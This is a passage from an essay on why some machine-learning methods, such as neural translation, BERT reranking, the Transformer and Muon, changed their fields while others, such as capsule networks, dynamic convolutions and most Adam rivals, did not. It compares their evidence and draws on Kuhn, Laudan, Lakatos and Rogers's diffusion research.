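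The first clear win came at the 2015 IWSLT evaluation, on translating TED talks from English to German. Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues (2016), in *Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality*, examined how. Professional translators had corrected the output of the neural system, built at Stanford, and of three older-style rivals. The neural output needed 26% less correction than the best rival's. These were the reductions by type of error, each against the rival that did best on it:

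| Type of error | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Word order | 50% |
| Placement of verbs | 70% |
| Word endings and other morphology | 19% |
| Choice of words | 17% |

German often puts the verb at the end of a clause, far from its position in English, and phrase-based systems were bad at moving words that far. Years of work on phrase tables had failed to fix this, but the neural system was much better at it. The neural system's quality fell faster than its rivals' as sentences got longer, though it stayed ahead.

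Neural systems took over more slowly at WMT, the largest shared evaluation in the field. *Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn, 2017) counts one purely neural entry in 2015, which was competitive but behind the traditional systems overall. In 2016 Edinburgh entered neural systems in eight translation directions. Among systems that used only the supplied data, they were best or tied for best in seven. *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016) gives two of the reasons. The team split rare words into pieces, which removed most of the vocabulary problem, and made extra training data by machine-translating ordinary text in the target language back into the source. By 2017 almost every entry was neural.

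Google was already switching. In its own test, people who knew both languages rated translations of isolated sentences from 0 to 6. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) gives English-to-Spanish scores of 4.89 for the phrase-based system then in service, 5.43 for the neural system and 5.50 for human translators. Its headline figure of 60% fewer errors means that the neural system closed, on average, 60% of the gap between the old system and human translators. The test sentences were fairly simple, so this figure probably overstates the improvement on harder text. Google began using the neural system for Chinese to English in September 2016, and by November was using it between English and eight languages, including Chinese. That was two years after the first paper, a little quicker than in speech.

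Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, later ran the experiment that was missing in speech. They trained a neural system and a phrase-based one on increasing amounts of the same English–Spanish text. With 0.4 million words, the neural system scored 1.6 BLEU and the phrase-based one 16.4. The neural system pulled ahead at around 24 million words, and with all 386 million it led 31.1 to 28.4. The two curves cross, as in Dotan and Milli's hypothetical case. A researcher with little translated text would have had good reason to reject the neural method, even though it won with more data.

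### Search: a doubtful decade, then one large jump

Search had the least promising start. The standard way to rank documents was BM25, a 1990s formula that scores a document by how often it contains the query's words and gives rare words more weight. During much of the 2010s, researchers published neural rankers that beat it, but the baselines were often poorly tuned, as audits had found in earlier search research. Lin (2018), in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, doubted that much of the reported progress was real.

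Microsoft's MS MARCO benchmark gave neural rankers far more training data. It has hundreds of thousands of real questions from Bing users and 8.8 million short passages that might answer them. The main score looks at the first ten results for each question:

$$\text{MRR@10} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \frac{1}{\text{rank}_q}$$

Here $\text{rank}_q$ is the position of the first passage labelled as relevant to question $q$. The question scores 1 if that passage is in first place, 1/2 if it is in second, and 0 if it is outside the first ten.

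At the start of January 2019, the best entry scored 0.281, against 0.165 for BM25. Tuning raised BM25 to about 0.19, so even here part of the early gain came from a weak baseline. Days later, Nogueira and Cho (2019), in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, reached about 0.36, 27% above the previous best. BERT was a network that Google had trained to fill in missing words in a large amount of text and had released a few months earlier. Nogueira and Cho used BM25 to fetch 1,000 passages per question, gave BERT the question and each passage together, and trained it to estimate whether the passage was relevant. They changed very little else, so here the first gain from the new method was also the decisive one.

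Most questions in MS MARCO have only one labelled passage, so a ranker that puts an equally good, unlabelled passage first gets no credit for it. Later that year, the TREC search evaluations ran a track in which assessors graded the results by hand, though for only 43 questions in the passage task. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Overview of the TREC 2019 Deep Learning Track*, found that rankers built on pretrained language models did best there too, ahead of traditional and other neural systems. Lin, who had been the most prominent sceptic, published *The Neural Hype, Justified!* in December 2019 and subtitled it a recantation.

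Search companies were already using models of this kind. Microsoft says it had used them in Bing since April 2019, and Google announced that October that BERT was helping with one in ten English-language searches in the United States. BERT needed a lot of computation. *ColBERT* (Khattab and Zaharia, 2020) reports that the smaller version took more than ten seconds to rerank 1,000 passages for one query on a graphics processor. Google used its own specialised chips to serve the results, and within a year had extended BERT to almost every query in English.

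## Which real gains changed little?

Speech, vision, translation and search all ended up with neural networks, but the features their early results shared don't guarantee that a method will change its field. Methods that had little effect could have the same features, such as a record on a respected benchmark or Geoffrey Hinton's name on the paper, and some of their gains were real.

### Attention and a cheaper substitute

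The neural translation systems that took over in 2016 were mostly recurrent networks, which work through a sentence one word at a time. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the recurrence and kept only the attention, in a design they called the Transformer. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, they give

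$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^T$ contains a score for every pair of words. The score is high when the query of one word matches the key of the other. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, stops the scores from growing too large. The softmax function turns each word's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the network uses the weights to average the values. It can do this for all the words at once, which suits graphics processors.

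*Pay Less Attention with Lightweight and Dynamic Convolutions* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, January 2019) replaced self-attention with convolutions, which need less computation. A convolution also takes a weighted average, but only over a window of neighbouring words, here from 3 in the lowest layer to 31 in the highest ones. In a network of this size, an ordinary convolution over 7 words would need about 7.3 million weights. Wu and colleagues' version needs only 112, few enough for the network to compute a new set for every word from that word alone. Its computation grows in proportion to the length of the sentence, while that of attention grows with the square of the length.

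Both designs took the same English-to-German test, with scores in BLEU:

| System | BLEU | Operations in training |
|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent network | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Best earlier group of networks | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Small Transformer, 2017 | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Large Transformer, 2017 | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Tuned Transformer, 2018 | 29.3 | not given |
| Dynamic convolutions, 2019 | 29.7 | not given |

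The small Transformer beat all earlier models with less than a twentieth of the computation of its closest rival. Dynamic convolutions then beat the large Transformer by 1.3 points, but some of that lead probably came from how the network was trained. Vaswani and colleagues trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors. Wu and colleagues used eight processors of the next generation and did not say how long training took. Judging by the batch sizes and step counts, their network processed up to 14 billion source tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 7.5 billion for the Transformer.

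The new network led by 0.4 points over the fairer baseline, the Transformer that Ott, Edunov and colleagues (2018) tuned for *Scaling Neural Machine Translation*. When Wu and colleagues trained each system three times and tested them on a separate set of sentences, both averaged 26.9. But the new network translated 20% faster. It also tied with the best Transformer on English to French and beat a strong one by 0.6 points on Chinese to English. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) used these results to dispute the growing belief that attention was better than convolution.

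By then, though, the Transformer was used for more than translation. BERT, which had just improved search rankings so much, was a Transformer, and researchers were starting to pretrain such networks on huge amounts of text and adapt them to many tasks. Dynamic convolutions did badly in this role when Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google (2022) pretrained ten designs at several sizes for *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. Enlarging the Transformer from 223 million to 738 million weights raised its average on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, from 74.0 to 78.3. Enlarging the dynamic-convolution network from 324 million to 1.2 billion weights lowered its average from 60.1 to 58.5, even though it got better at the pretraining task itself. Tay and colleagues thought convolutions were poorly suited to comparing two passages in the same input, which many SuperGLUE tasks require.

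One weakness of this evidence is that another Google team had rebuilt dynamic convolutions in the same software and got 17.0 BLEU on English to German, against 26.6 for a plain Transformer. Their 17.0 is so far below the original result that the software or the training settings probably did not suit the method. *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) found that pretrained convolutional networks could beat Transformers in some settings, and warned against confusing the benefits of pretraining with those of the architecture. Researchers did much less of this kind of work on convolutions than on Transformers, so it is hard to say how much convolutions could have improved.

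### Capsule networks

In an ordinary image network, each unit outputs one number for how strongly it detects its pattern. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) grouped units into capsules that each output a vector, a list of numbers with a length and a direction. The length represents the probability that a particular part is present in the image, and the direction represents the part's properties, such as its tilt or stroke thickness.

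Each capsule $i$ makes a prediction $\hat{u}_{j|i}$ of the output of each capsule $j$ in the layer above. The network adds up the predictions for $j$ with weights $c_{ij}$, then shrinks the total to a length below 1:

$$s_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat{u}_{j|i}, \qquad v_j = \frac{\|s_j\|^2}{1+\|s_j\|^2}\,\frac{s_j}{\|s_j\|}$$

Next it raises $c_{ij}$ wherever the prediction $\hat{u}_{j|i}$ points the same way as the result $v_j$, and repeats the calculation, for three rounds in total. So if the capsules for a loop and a curved stroke both predict a 6 of the same size and tilt, the network sends both outputs to the capsule for 6.

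On the MNIST digit benchmark, the capsule network got 0.25% of the images wrong, against 0.39% for a conventional network with four times as many weights. That is 36% fewer errors, but the difference is only 14 images, which is less than two standard errors if the two networks make unrelated mistakes. Two harder tests gave better evidence. On ten million test images of pairs of digits that almost completely overlapped, the capsule network got 5.2% wrong and a conventional one 8.1%. On slightly distorted digits, unlike any in their training data, a capsule network got 79% right and a conventional one 66%, although the two did equally well on normal digits.

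Capsule networks did less well on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Seven of them together had an error rate of 10.6%, about what conventional networks got when researchers first tried them on this dataset. Sabour and colleagues explained that capsules do better when they can account for everything in an image, and that the backgrounds in these photographs vary too much. They compared capsules with recurrent networks for speech at the start of the century. They wrote that there were fundamental reasons to think the approach was better, but that it would probably need "a lot more small insights" to beat a highly developed technology.

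Those insights did not come, or too few of them did. *Momentum Capsule Networks* (2022) puts the CIFAR-10 error of recent capsule networks at about 9%, compared with 3% for conventional networks. On ImageNet, *Capsule networks with non-iterative cluster routing* (2021) reports a top-five accuracy of 89.0%, or an error of 11%. That is better than an earlier capsule network, but the winner of the 2014 ImageNet contest had already reached an error of 6.7%.

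Capsules were also a poor fit for the available hardware. Chips and compilers are optimised for a few standard operations, above all the multiplication of large matrices, which engineers have tuned by hand. In *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) found that capsule operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but poorly on graphics processors and Google's chips, which most machine-learning research uses. Their best workaround, building capsules from standard operations, required copying and rearranging about 100 times more data than necessary. According to the survey *Learning with Capsules* (2022), Barham and Isard's capsule model needed about a quarter of the operations and a sixteenth of the weights of a conventional network, but ran much more slowly and ran out of memory sooner.

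This made capsules a favourite example of a good idea held back by slow hardware, including in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). But slow hardware does not directly explain their error rates. Researchers did train capsule networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and they made more mistakes than conventional networks. Slow hardware may have kept people from finding improvements, as it did with speech networks in the 1990s. The design may also have been at fault. Capsule networks were invented to build a tree of parts and wholes for each image, and *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023) challenges the assumption that they do.

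### Many rivals to Adam, and Muon

An optimiser is the rule that changes a network's weights during training. Since 2014 the usual choice has been Adam, which changes each weight $w$ by

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient (the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the error) and $v$ is a running average of the gradient squared. $\eta$ sets the size of the step and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A weight with large, erratic gradients therefore takes smaller steps. Lipton and Steinhardt point out in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* that the paper introducing Adam contained an incorrect convergence proof, so Adam's success evidently did not depend on the proof.

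Researchers have published many optimisers since, usually with experiments in which the new one beats Adam. Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020), in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, compared the popular ones on the same tasks with the same amounts of tuning. The best optimiser changed from task to task, and none of the newer ones beat Adam consistently. Many of the gains may have been real on the tasks in the original papers. But someone with a different task had no way to know which optimiser to pick, and trying them all takes more work than most of the gains are worth.

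Muon is the main exception. Adam treats every weight separately, while Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix. Any gradient matrix $G$ can be split into directions $U$ and $V$ and a set of strengths $\Sigma$, and Muon throws the strengths away:

$$G = U\Sigma V^T \;\longrightarrow\; UV^T$$

A few strong directions usually dominate the gradient, and Muon gives the weaker ones equal weight in the update. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) finds, in a simplified model, that this makes the learning rates for common and rare items in the training data more similar. In practice, Muon approximates this equal weighting with matrix multiplications, which run fast on graphics processors.

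Muon first drew attention in a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Keller Jordan, who introduced it in late 2024, reported that it improved the speed record by a factor of 1.35. This kind of contest guards fairly well against weak baselines, because every entrant has a reason to speed up the current record-holding method before adding anything new.

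Then, in early 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that in large-scale tests Muon needed only about half the computation of AdamW, the standard version of Adam, to reach the same loss. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot first had to add weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and adjust the size of the updates for each group of weights. It then trained Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights, on 5.7 trillion tokens. *MuonAll* also describes a separate test on models of up to about 4 billion weights, in which Muon again reached a given loss with fewer tokens.

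There were doubts about still larger models. In theory, Muon would add only 0.5% to the computation of a training run the size of Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, but *Dion* (2025) concluded that the real figure would be higher because existing software repeated some of the work on many chips. The largest published comparison among these, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), used models with 30 billion and 72 billion weights in total. Muon matched or beat AdamW at the usual batch size, the amount of text per update. Muon improved further with bigger batches, which let more chips work in parallel, while AdamW did not. Matching or beating AdamW is a much weaker result than a saving of one half, so the saving evidently depends on the set-up.

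In September 2026, *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* described Muon as increasingly common in language model pretraining. Its theory is still incomplete, and users generally keep AdamW for some parts of the network. Researchers have also begun to propose small improvements to Muon. *MUON+* (2026), for example, adds one normalisation step and reports lower error than Muon on every model it tested. Muon+ may be an advance, but many optimisers that failed to replace Adam had similar results.

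### Changes to the Transformer

The Transformer has attracted as many attempted improvements as Adam. The Google team that got 17.0 BLEU from dynamic convolutions was testing more than 40 of them. Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, put each change into the same network of about 223 million weights, with the same software and training settings. They pretrained it on web text, then tested it on language understanding, summarisation and answering questions. Separately, they trained it to translate. Most of the changes did not help. These are some of their results:

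| Version | Pretraining loss | BLEU | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 1.838 | 26.62 | 3.50 |
| SwiGLU | 1.789 | 27.02 | 3.53 |
| RMS normalisation | 1.821 | 27.14 | 3.68 |
| Mixture of experts | 1.785 | 26.94 | 3.20 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 1.821 | 26.82 | 2.24 |
| Universal Transformer | 2.053 | 23.91 | 0.88 |

SwiGLU lets one half of a layer's signal turn the other half up or down. RMS normalisation is a simpler way to keep the numbers inside the network at a steady size. Both are small changes, neither slows the network, and they are now common in language models. A mixture of experts has many sub-networks but uses only a few for each word, so it can have far more weights for about the same computation. Moonlight and both models in the largest Muon comparison are built this way.

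The changes that helped were mostly minor, made the network bigger or slower, or came from people who already used the same Google software. Narang and colleagues took this last group as a sign that gains often depend on details of the implementation. They also wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques to ask whether the team had implemented them correctly. Six replied, and all confirmed that the code was correct.

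The shared settings were those of the plain Transformer, which may have put the new designs at a disadvantage. This is Bourlard's old complaint that a tuned system makes anything new look worse. Narang and colleagues tested this possibility on the Universal Transformer, which reuses one layer repeatedly. They tried 25 configurations, and only two improved on their first attempt. The best closed about 60% of the gap to the plain Transformer, so better settings helped but did not make the Universal Transformer the stronger model. Tuning can also make a new idea look better than it is. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a 2018 study which found that the gains in a series of language models came from better tuning, and that a well-tuned older network beat them all.

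Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 newer variants and a model of 1.2 billion weights. They trained the unmodified model from three random starts to measure how much its score varied by chance. It averaged 48.3% across 12 benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points between runs. Six variants beat it by more than chance seemed to explain, six fell short by more than that, and seven were too close to call. Because some of the 19 variants could pass this test by luck, the team also applied a stricter threshold, and only two gains passed, of 0.9 and 0.7 points. In a model of 3 billion weights, the variant with the smaller gain failed to train from any of three random starts.

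Zhao and colleagues' results also show that pretraining loss can be misleading. One variant replaced the softmax in attention with a simpler function. Its pretraining loss was only 2.4% worse than the original's, but its benchmark average was 16 points lower. A combination of two changes was too close to call at 1.2 billion weights but came top at 3 billion, so tests on small models can miss good ideas as well as let bad ones through. Zhao and colleagues also did not tune the settings for each variant.

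Tay and colleagues found much the same with bigger design changes. In their experiments, the plain Transformer improved fastest as computation increased, though it was not the best design at every size. They advised caution about using a design that drastically changes attention for an expensive training run.

### The Netflix Prize

The Netflix Prize produced a real gain on a hidden test set, but Netflix never used the winning blend of 104 algorithms. Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, two Netflix engineers, explained in 2012 that the company did use two algorithms from an earlier blend of 107, which won an interim prize in 2007 for improving on Netflix's own system by 8.43%.

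One of the two algorithms was matrix factorisation, which describes each customer and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating by multiplying the lists together. The other was a restricted Boltzmann machine, the same kind of model that Hinton's group later used to pretrain speech networks. A blend of the two had a typical error of 0.88 stars, against about 0.95 for the old system. That is an improvement of roughly 7.5%, so two algorithms gave nearly nine tenths of the gain from all 107. Even these two needed work to handle Netflix's data, because their inventors had built them for 100 million ratings and Netflix had more than 5 billion.

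### What each gain lacked

Dynamic convolutions had no clear lead on the tasks people were moving to. Their 0.4-point lead in translation matched SwiGLU's in the Google comparison, but SwiGLU also helped in pretraining and required changing only one small part of the network. Using dynamic convolutions meant replacing attention, and their gain disappeared on the validation sentences.

Like deep networks for speech in 2009, capsules had a gain on a small test and a good argument. They also did better than conventional networks on two harder digit tests, but not on photographs. In speech, the relative gain grew from 6% to about a third as the tests got harder. Capsules made a third fewer errors than conventional networks on MNIST but three times as many on CIFAR-10. Better hardware might have changed this, but nobody had a result that justified building it.

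Adam's other rivals gave inconsistent gains, and most of the Transformer changes gave none outside the software and model size where their inventors had tested them. Muon had both problems to some extent, since its savings varied and it needed adjusting before it worked at scale. But its savings remained large despite these problems, and other groups could check them on their own models.

The Netflix winners' gain was the best measured of these, but Netflix's product did not need it. The company could get most of the benefit from two algorithms, and star ratings mattered less to it after the move to streaming.

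## What made some narrow results persuasive?

In their first results, capsule networks made 36% fewer errors than a conventional network, and tandem speech features made about 35% fewer than a Gaussian recogniser, but neither changed its field. Deep networks for speech did, although they made only about 6% fewer errors at first. The size of the first gain is therefore a poor guide to whether a result will change its field, and other features must matter more.

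### Eight candidate features

Eight features recur in these histories. Most of them give people outside the original group a reason to expect the gain in their own work.

- The method beat a strong baseline that its rivals had tuned. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, researchers justify a new algorithm largely by beating the state of the art, so almost every published method beats something. A gain means more when the people who built the baseline wanted it to win.
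- Its advantage grew with scale, meaning more data, more computing power or a larger model.
- The same recipe worked on further tasks. Narang, Fedus and colleagues think that changes to the Transformer tend to spread if they help reliably across many tasks.
- Groups with no stake in the method repeated the gain.
- It fitted existing systems, so trying it meant replacing only one part.
- It removed hand-built parts, such as hand-designed image features, which left less expert work to redo for each new task.
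- Its errors were of a different kind from the old method's, a sign that it had picked up new information.
- The field had stopped improving, so people had less to lose by changing.

### Fifteen methods compared

The first seven methods below became standard choices or, in Muon's case, are becoming one. The other eight did not, though a few found some use. For methods that spread, only evidence from before most of the field switched counts. The others have no such date, so later evidence counts too. "Part" means the results were mixed, and "unclear" means the evidence is thin.

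| Method | Strong baseline | Grows with scale | Further tasks | Outside repetition | Fits existing systems | Removes hand-built parts | Different errors | Stalled field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks, speech | yes | unclear | yes | yes | yes | part | yes | part |
| Convolutional networks, images | yes | unclear | yes | yes | part | yes | unclear | part |
| Neural translation | yes | unclear | yes | yes | no | part | yes | unclear |
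| Transformer | yes | unclear | yes | yes | part | no | unclear | no |
| BERT, search | yes | unclear | yes | yes | yes | no | unclear | yes |
| Muon | yes | unclear | part | yes | yes | no | unclear | yes |
| SwiGLU and RMS normalisation | yes | unclear | yes | part | yes | no | unclear | no |
| Hybrids, speech, 1990s | no | unclear | part | unclear | part | no | unclear | no |
| Tandem features, speech | yes | unclear | part | unclear | yes | no | yes | part |
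| Neural rankers before BERT | no | unclear | unclear | no | unclear | unclear | unclear | yes |
| Dynamic convolutions | part | no | part | no | part | no | unclear | no |
| Capsule networks | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Adam's other rivals | no | unclear | no | no | yes | no | unclear | yes |
| Most Transformer changes | no | unclear | no | no | yes | no | unclear | no |
| Netflix Prize blend | yes | unclear | unclear | unclear | no | no | unclear | unclear |

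The two groups differ most in whether the method succeeded on further tasks and whether outsiders repeated the result. No method in the lower group has a clear "yes" on either. Beating a strong baseline distinguishes the groups almost as well, but tandem features and the Netflix blend both did that and neither had a wider effect.

Comparing methods from the same field is fairer because the people, money and machines are more alike. Five pairs are reasonable: deep networks and tandem features in speech, the Transformer and dynamic convolutions, BERT and the earlier neural rankers, Muon and Adam's other rivals, and SwiGLU with RMS normalisation and the other Transformer changes. If "unclear" counts as not showing a feature, the method that spread did better on further tasks and on replication by outsiders in all five pairs. It did better on strength of baseline in four pairs, and the speech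 pair tied because both methods beat a strong baseline.

Three features appear both in results that changed a field and in results that did not. Muon arrived when optimiser research had stalled, but so did every optimiser that failed to replace Adam. Capsule networks made different errors from conventional networks but did not replace them. A method that fits existing systems is easy to try, but the fit can also limit how much it changes, as it did with tandem features. Neural translation did not fit existing systems and replaced them entirely.

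The evidence on scale is surprisingly poor. People often explain the rise of deep learning by its growing advantage with data and computing power, but before the field switched, nobody had properly measured this for any of the seven methods that spread. Koehn and Knowles published their crossing curves for translation in 2017, after Google had moved. Even a confirmed gain may change with model size. When Zhao and colleagues enlarged their test model from 1.2 to 3 billion weights, seven promising variants still beat the baseline, but their order changed so much that the rank correlation was −0.27 (1 would mean the same order, and −1 the reverse). A lead in the small model was some evidence of a lead in the larger one, but not of how large that lead would be.

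Results at large scale also persuade only some people. Dotan and Milli argue that ImageNet moved the field towards deep learning and also towards testing methods with plentiful data and computing power, the conditions in which deep learning does best. A hospital with 500 scans, or anyone worried about energy use or privacy, might reasonably rank the same methods differently.

On the features that predict whether a method spreads, SwiGLU and RMS normalisation score almost as well as the methods that redirected a field, yet they are small adjustments to the Transformer. So those features don't predict how much a method will change a field. Whether it removes hand-built parts may be a better predictor. The influential methods in speech, vision and translation all removed at least some of these parts, and researchers then had new problems to work on. This pattern is only tentative, because the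 Transformer and BERT are exceptions.

### Choosing before the evidence is in

At the end of 2009, deep networks for speech had no result on a realistic task, and IBM had already scored better on TIMIT with Gaussian mixtures. The networks could gain most of the features in the table only after someone had worked on them.

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn thought that the sciences would have had very few revolutions if hard-headed people had judged new theories only by the problems solved so far. Early converts have to decide "less on past achievement than on future promise." Kuhn thought they are more willing to do so when the old approach has run into a crisis and something about the new one makes a few people believe in it, even if it isn't a good reason to. Those people then improve the new approach until they have arguments that persuade everyone else.

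Deng fits this description fairly well. Progress on his own model had stalled, and the network made different errors, which gave him a specific reason for hope. But a crisis does not seem necessary, since the Transformer arrived while neural translation was improving quickly, and Gaussian systems were still getting better in 2009.

Kuhn's revolutions were also much slower. Copernicus made few converts for almost a century after his death, while the large speech companies switched within about three years. Kuhn says conversion is slow partly because rival camps disagree about which problems matter and what counts as a solution. Speech researchers on both sides wanted a lower word error rate on the same recordings, so they could settle much of the argument by experiment.

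Some of Kuhn's examples also suggest that a test is more persuasive when a method's opponents expect the method to fail, because they can't easily say that its inventors picked an easy test. Poisson, an opponent of the wave theory of light, worked out that it implied a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow, which seemed absurd. Fresnel showed that the spot was there, and French resistance to the theory soon collapsed. Object detection was a milder case in computer vision, where doubters had asked whether success on ImageNet would carry over to it.

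### How fast a method is improving

Larry Laudan gave a more definite answer than Kuhn. As Fischer (2025) summarises it in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, scientists should accept the theory or tradition that has solved the most problems, weighted by importance, but may pursue one that has solved fewer if it is solving them faster.

On the TIMIT speech benchmark, Toronto's best phone error rate fell from 23.0% in 2009 to 20.5% in 2010. IBM's best system, which adapted to each speaker, improved from 20.0% to 19.2% over the same period. By Laudan's rule, a company that needed a speech recogniser in 2010 should have chosen IBM's approach, while a researcher with several years to work on the problem should have considered Toronto's.

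The rule looks a little too good here. Two scores are hardly a trend, and a new method often improves quickly at first because nobody has yet made the easy improvements. Fischer's objection is that the rule is of little help in choosing between new ideas. Laudan does not explain how to measure the rate or weigh one problem against another, and a brand-new idea has no rate yet. Capsules illustrate the difficulty. By 2022 their error on small colour photographs had fallen only from 10.6% to about 9%, which was a good reason to stop, but nobody had that information in 2017. (Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, criticised the rule too, using the dispute over whether cognitive science was worth pursuing.)

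Imre Lakatos, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, also considered the kind of success. *Science and Pseudoscience* (Lakatos, 1973) describes a research programme as a hard core of ideas with a belt of adjustable assumptions that protects it from awkward facts. A progressive programme predicts new and surprising facts, while a degenerating one keeps adjusting its assumptions to explain known facts. His favourite example of progress was Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return in seventy-two years.

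For a type of machine-learning model, the nearest equivalent to such a prediction is probably success on a task that nobody had in mind when they designed the recipe. Microsoft's use of the Bing recipe on Switchboard without changes is a good example. The capsule researchers' explanation that backgrounds in photographs vary too much looks more like an adjustment to protect the original idea. It may well be true, but it came after the poor result and did not lead to a better one.

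Lakatos also wanted people to be lenient with young research programmes, because they can take decades to become progressive. Neural networks for speech support his view. But leniency doesn't help researchers decide when to abandon a programme, and it protects bad ideas as well as slow ones.

### Weighing the cost

The philosophers Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, treat the choice of which idea to pursue more like an investment, comparing the expected benefits with the effort required. They also explain why two incompatible ideas can both deserve work: scientists can research both, even though they can't accept both as correct.

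Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, put the comparison into a formula. Written compactly, the worth of pursuing an idea $H$ is

$$P(H) = \sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid \text{pursue } H)\,\big[V(o) - C(o)\big]$$

Researchers can accept the idea, reject it or remain undecided, and $o$ is one of these outcomes. $V(o)$ is what they gain from that outcome, and $C(o)$ is the time, money and work needed to reach it.

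An example with invented numbers shows how Microsoft's choice could make sense. Suppose that two internships cost 1 unit, and that networks have a 5% chance of taking over speech recognition, which would be worth 200 units to the company. Ignoring any benefit from the other outcomes, funding the internships is worth 0.05 × 200 − 1 = 9 units on average. With the same 5% chance, immediately rebuilding the product around networks at a cost of 300 units would lose the company 290 units on average.

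Microsoft also increased its investment gradually. Penn and Bauer recommend something similar for research funding in general, adjusting support over time instead of judging a project's worth once. Switchboard was a particularly good next step after voice search because success would have justified a larger investment and failure would have confirmed that TIMIT had misled people again. Duerr and Fischer describe the search for the Higgs boson similarly, since physicists expected to learn a lot whether or not they found it.

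The formula also shows how ideas that take little effort to test can mislead people. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues warn of "illusions of pursuitworthiness", in which scientists overrate ideas because deep learning has made them quick and easy to follow up. Their subject is the use of AI in science, but something similar may happen with optimisers and changes to the Transformer. Researchers can often test these by editing a few lines of code, so even a poor idea may get an afternoon's work. This may help explain why so many small gains are published but so few last.

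### Why people adopt new things

The decision to accept a method resembles a farmer's decision to plant a new crop, which sociologists have studied for decades. Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations*, in its 1983 edition, reports that Iowa farmers took nine years on average to decide on hybrid corn after hearing of it, but about two years for a new weed spray. Rogers put much of the difference between innovations down to five attributes, as potential users see them. Here is how they match the features of a persuasive result:

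| Rogers's attribute | Meaning | Matching feature |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | better than what it replaces | strong baseline, growth with scale, further tasks |
| Compatibility | suits people's needs, values and experience | fit with existing systems |
| Complexity | hard to understand or use, which slows adoption | removal of hand-built parts, which makes a method simpler |
| Trialability | people can test it on a small scale | fit with existing systems |
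| Observability | others can see the results | outside repetition, especially on public benchmarks |

This table has no clear place for different errors or a stalled field. A researcher who takes up a method plans to spend years improving it, while a farmer who buys weed spray just wants it to work this season. Kuhn and Laudan are therefore better guides to why researchers pursue a method, and Rogers is a better guide to why people accept one.

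In the studies that Rogers collected, the five attributes explained 49% to 87% of the variation in how fast innovations spread. But most researchers had measured the attributes after people had decided, which Rogers called "postdiction instead of prediction." Thirty years later, Kapoor, Dwivedi and Williams (2014), in *Rogers' Innovation Adoption Attributes*, reviewed 226 studies and found that 78% of those on relative advantage still examined decisions already made. Trialability had the highest share of studies that tried to predict adoption, at 14%. People who already use a product have a reason to describe it as better, so these studies may overstate how well the attributes predict adoption.

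A method can also spread faster than the evidence for it, so explaining why people adopted it doesn't show that they were right to. The number of CAT scanners, which build images from X-rays, rose in the United States from 6 in 1973 to 1,471 in 1980. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the scanners had spread without detailed proof that they were safe and effective. They were a real advance, and their inventors won a Nobel Prize, but some hospitals may have bought them for prestige.

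### Reasons to doubt the pattern

The comparison of fifteen methods has the same weakness as most of the studies of Rogers's attributes, because whoever assigns the scores knows which methods won. Hindsight can easily influence a score of "part". The scores also depend heavily on the date of scoring. At the end of 2009, deep networks for speech would have looked much like capsules in 2017, with a gain on a small test, a good argument and different errors. Nobody could have told the two apart by using the table to score their first papers.

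The fifteen methods also amount to fewer than fifteen independent cases. Five of the seven successes are neural networks, and the other two are ways of building or training them. Some of the same people were involved, including Hinton in speech and vision, and Sutskever in vision and translation. Success in one field probably made researchers in the next more willing to try neural networks, regardless of the evidence in their own field.

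Some of the match could be luck. A meaningless feature that favoured one method in each pair at random would favour the winner in all five pairs one time in 32. With eight such features, the chance that at least one would do so is about 22%. Two features matched in all five pairs, but they aren't independent, because outsiders often repeat a gain by trying the method on a task of their own. The two may amount to one feature, which is whether the gain holds when other people try the method on other tasks.

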